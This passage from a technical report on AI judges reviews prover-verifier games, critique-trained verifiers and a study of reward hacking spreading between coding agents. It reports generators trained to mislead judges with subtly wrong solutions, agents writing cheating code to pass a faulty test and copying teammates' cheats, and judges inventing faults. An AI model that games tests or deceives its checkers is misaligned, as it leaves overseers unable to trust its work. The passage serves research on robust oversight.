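| Qwen3-235B, no judge | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The trained judge's approvals were also three to five times as likely to be right as the other judge's when both accepted the same share of solutions.

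Better verdicts explain only part of the improvement. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with the true ones, accuracy on the hard mathematics problems was 5.2 points higher with the untrained judge's criticisms than with a bare message that the solution seemed wrong. The trained judge's criticisms added another 3.2 points.

They then trained a generator inside the loop, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. The judge's comments could help the generator find the answer but did not count toward its reward, so training did not push it to win the judge's approval. The share of hard problems it solved on the first attempt, with no judge present, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain.

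The method needs reference solutions during training, and many agent tasks don't have them. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether it works for programming or open-ended reasoning.

### Training against a generator that tries to mislead

A judge trained on a fixed set of mistakes may miss the ones a generator learns to make later. In a prover-verifier game, a generator (the prover) searches for mistakes that the judge (the verifier) will accept, and these become training data for the judge.

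Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set up such a game at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. The generator gets the highest reward for convincing the judge of a correct solution when its role is "helpful", and of an incorrect one when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a fresh judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all the rounds so far, and the generator starts again against the new judge.

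A perfect judge would be complete and sound. Completeness means that it accepts the helpful generator's solutions, all of which are correct. Soundness means that it rejects every wrong solution that a generator of the same kind could produce. In this report's terms, its false rejection and false acceptance rates would both be zero, even when the generator is trying to deceive it.

The judges became harder to fool, but not impossible. The sneaky generator needed more training in each round to find convincing wrong solutions, and the flaws in those solutions became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the judges with newly trained generators, including one rewarded only for the judge's score. Judges with a thousandth of the generator's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth round. Judges ten times larger withstood every attack after the first round, at least for the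 8,000 training steps the researchers tried. A judge as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the generator could predict its mistakes more easily.

The game also made correct solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful generator's work more accurately as the rounds progressed. When the researchers trained a generator only to be correct, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. But it solved about 80 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for the helpful generator. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax.

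Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this problem by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solution so that the judge can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for a wrong answer. It receives the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

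On new problems, the translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 percent. A generator trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee point out that this generator could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers, so a judge still has to catch those.

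### Will a judge trained to reject invent faults?

A judge that earns reward for every rejection would learn to find fault with everything. None of these training methods uses that reward, but some can still encourage too much rejection. Wu and Raghunathan's generator failed more than 80 percent of its attempts at the training problems, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have earned most of the reward for correct verdicts.

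The main safeguard is the teacher, which sees the reference solution and so has less reason to guess at a fault, but this doesn't always work. In one example, the trained judge correctly rejected a solution to a problem about a slow watch, but in its explanation it called the elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then calculated 140 hours itself.

The prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues instead reward the judge for scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones, so it gains nothing by giving everything a low score. Because their judge produces only a score, it can't describe faults that don't exist, but it also can't explain a rejection. Anthropic's evaluator had to tie its findings to agreed requirements and a running program, so a person or the generator could check whether a reported fault was real.

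DeepSeekMath-V2 has the most direct safeguard, the model that checks the judge's criticisms. Shao and colleagues multiply the judge's reward for an accurate mark by that model's rating of the criticism. The table shows how this works when a flawed proof should get a mark of 0 and a sound one 1.

| Proof | Judge's response | Mark reward | Criticism rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Reports no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
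| Flawed | Invents a fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Finds the real fault, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Invents a fault, gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Reports no fault, gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the top row shows, the check catches invented faults but not missed ones, because it is instructed to treat a report of no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's mark penalizes leniency, and the penalty is smaller for proofs with minor errors. The correct mark for such a proof is 0.5, so a judge that gives it 1 still earns half the reward.

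As the generator improved, Shao and colleagues also needed labels for new and harder proofs. They had the judge analyze each proof many times and used the checking model to confirm any faults the judge reported. A proof received the lower mark if enough analyses had confirmed faults, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

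Analyzing a proof repeatedly helps if the judge sometimes notices the flaw. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each time, it would miss the flaw in all 64 analyses only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the judge never notices, the flawed proof gets full marks, and later training teaches the judge to accept it. Fresh labels from people or other models are the best protection against this.

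### A rejected cheat can still spread

Even correct rejections may not stop bad work from influencing other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents to report such problems and not to write code aimed at particular tests. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs, often with labels showing which had been accepted.

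In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and labelled them. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate of 0.6 percent. Afterwards, 172 agents saw a cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, yet 59 of them cheated too.

It is unclear how many of those 59 would have cheated anyway. In another experiment, the same model cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the record was empty, but in 30 of 68 when its instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. Nearly all agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, while a smaller majority copied one labelled as rejected. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

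Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Agents may take an accepted label as permission to cheat, and the program shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails. Rejecting the program removes that permission, but agents can still see the method. The effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in the record.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

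Each of Vaid's tasks had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying. Until someone does, developers have a reason to keep an audit's planted bad items out of any record that working agents can read.
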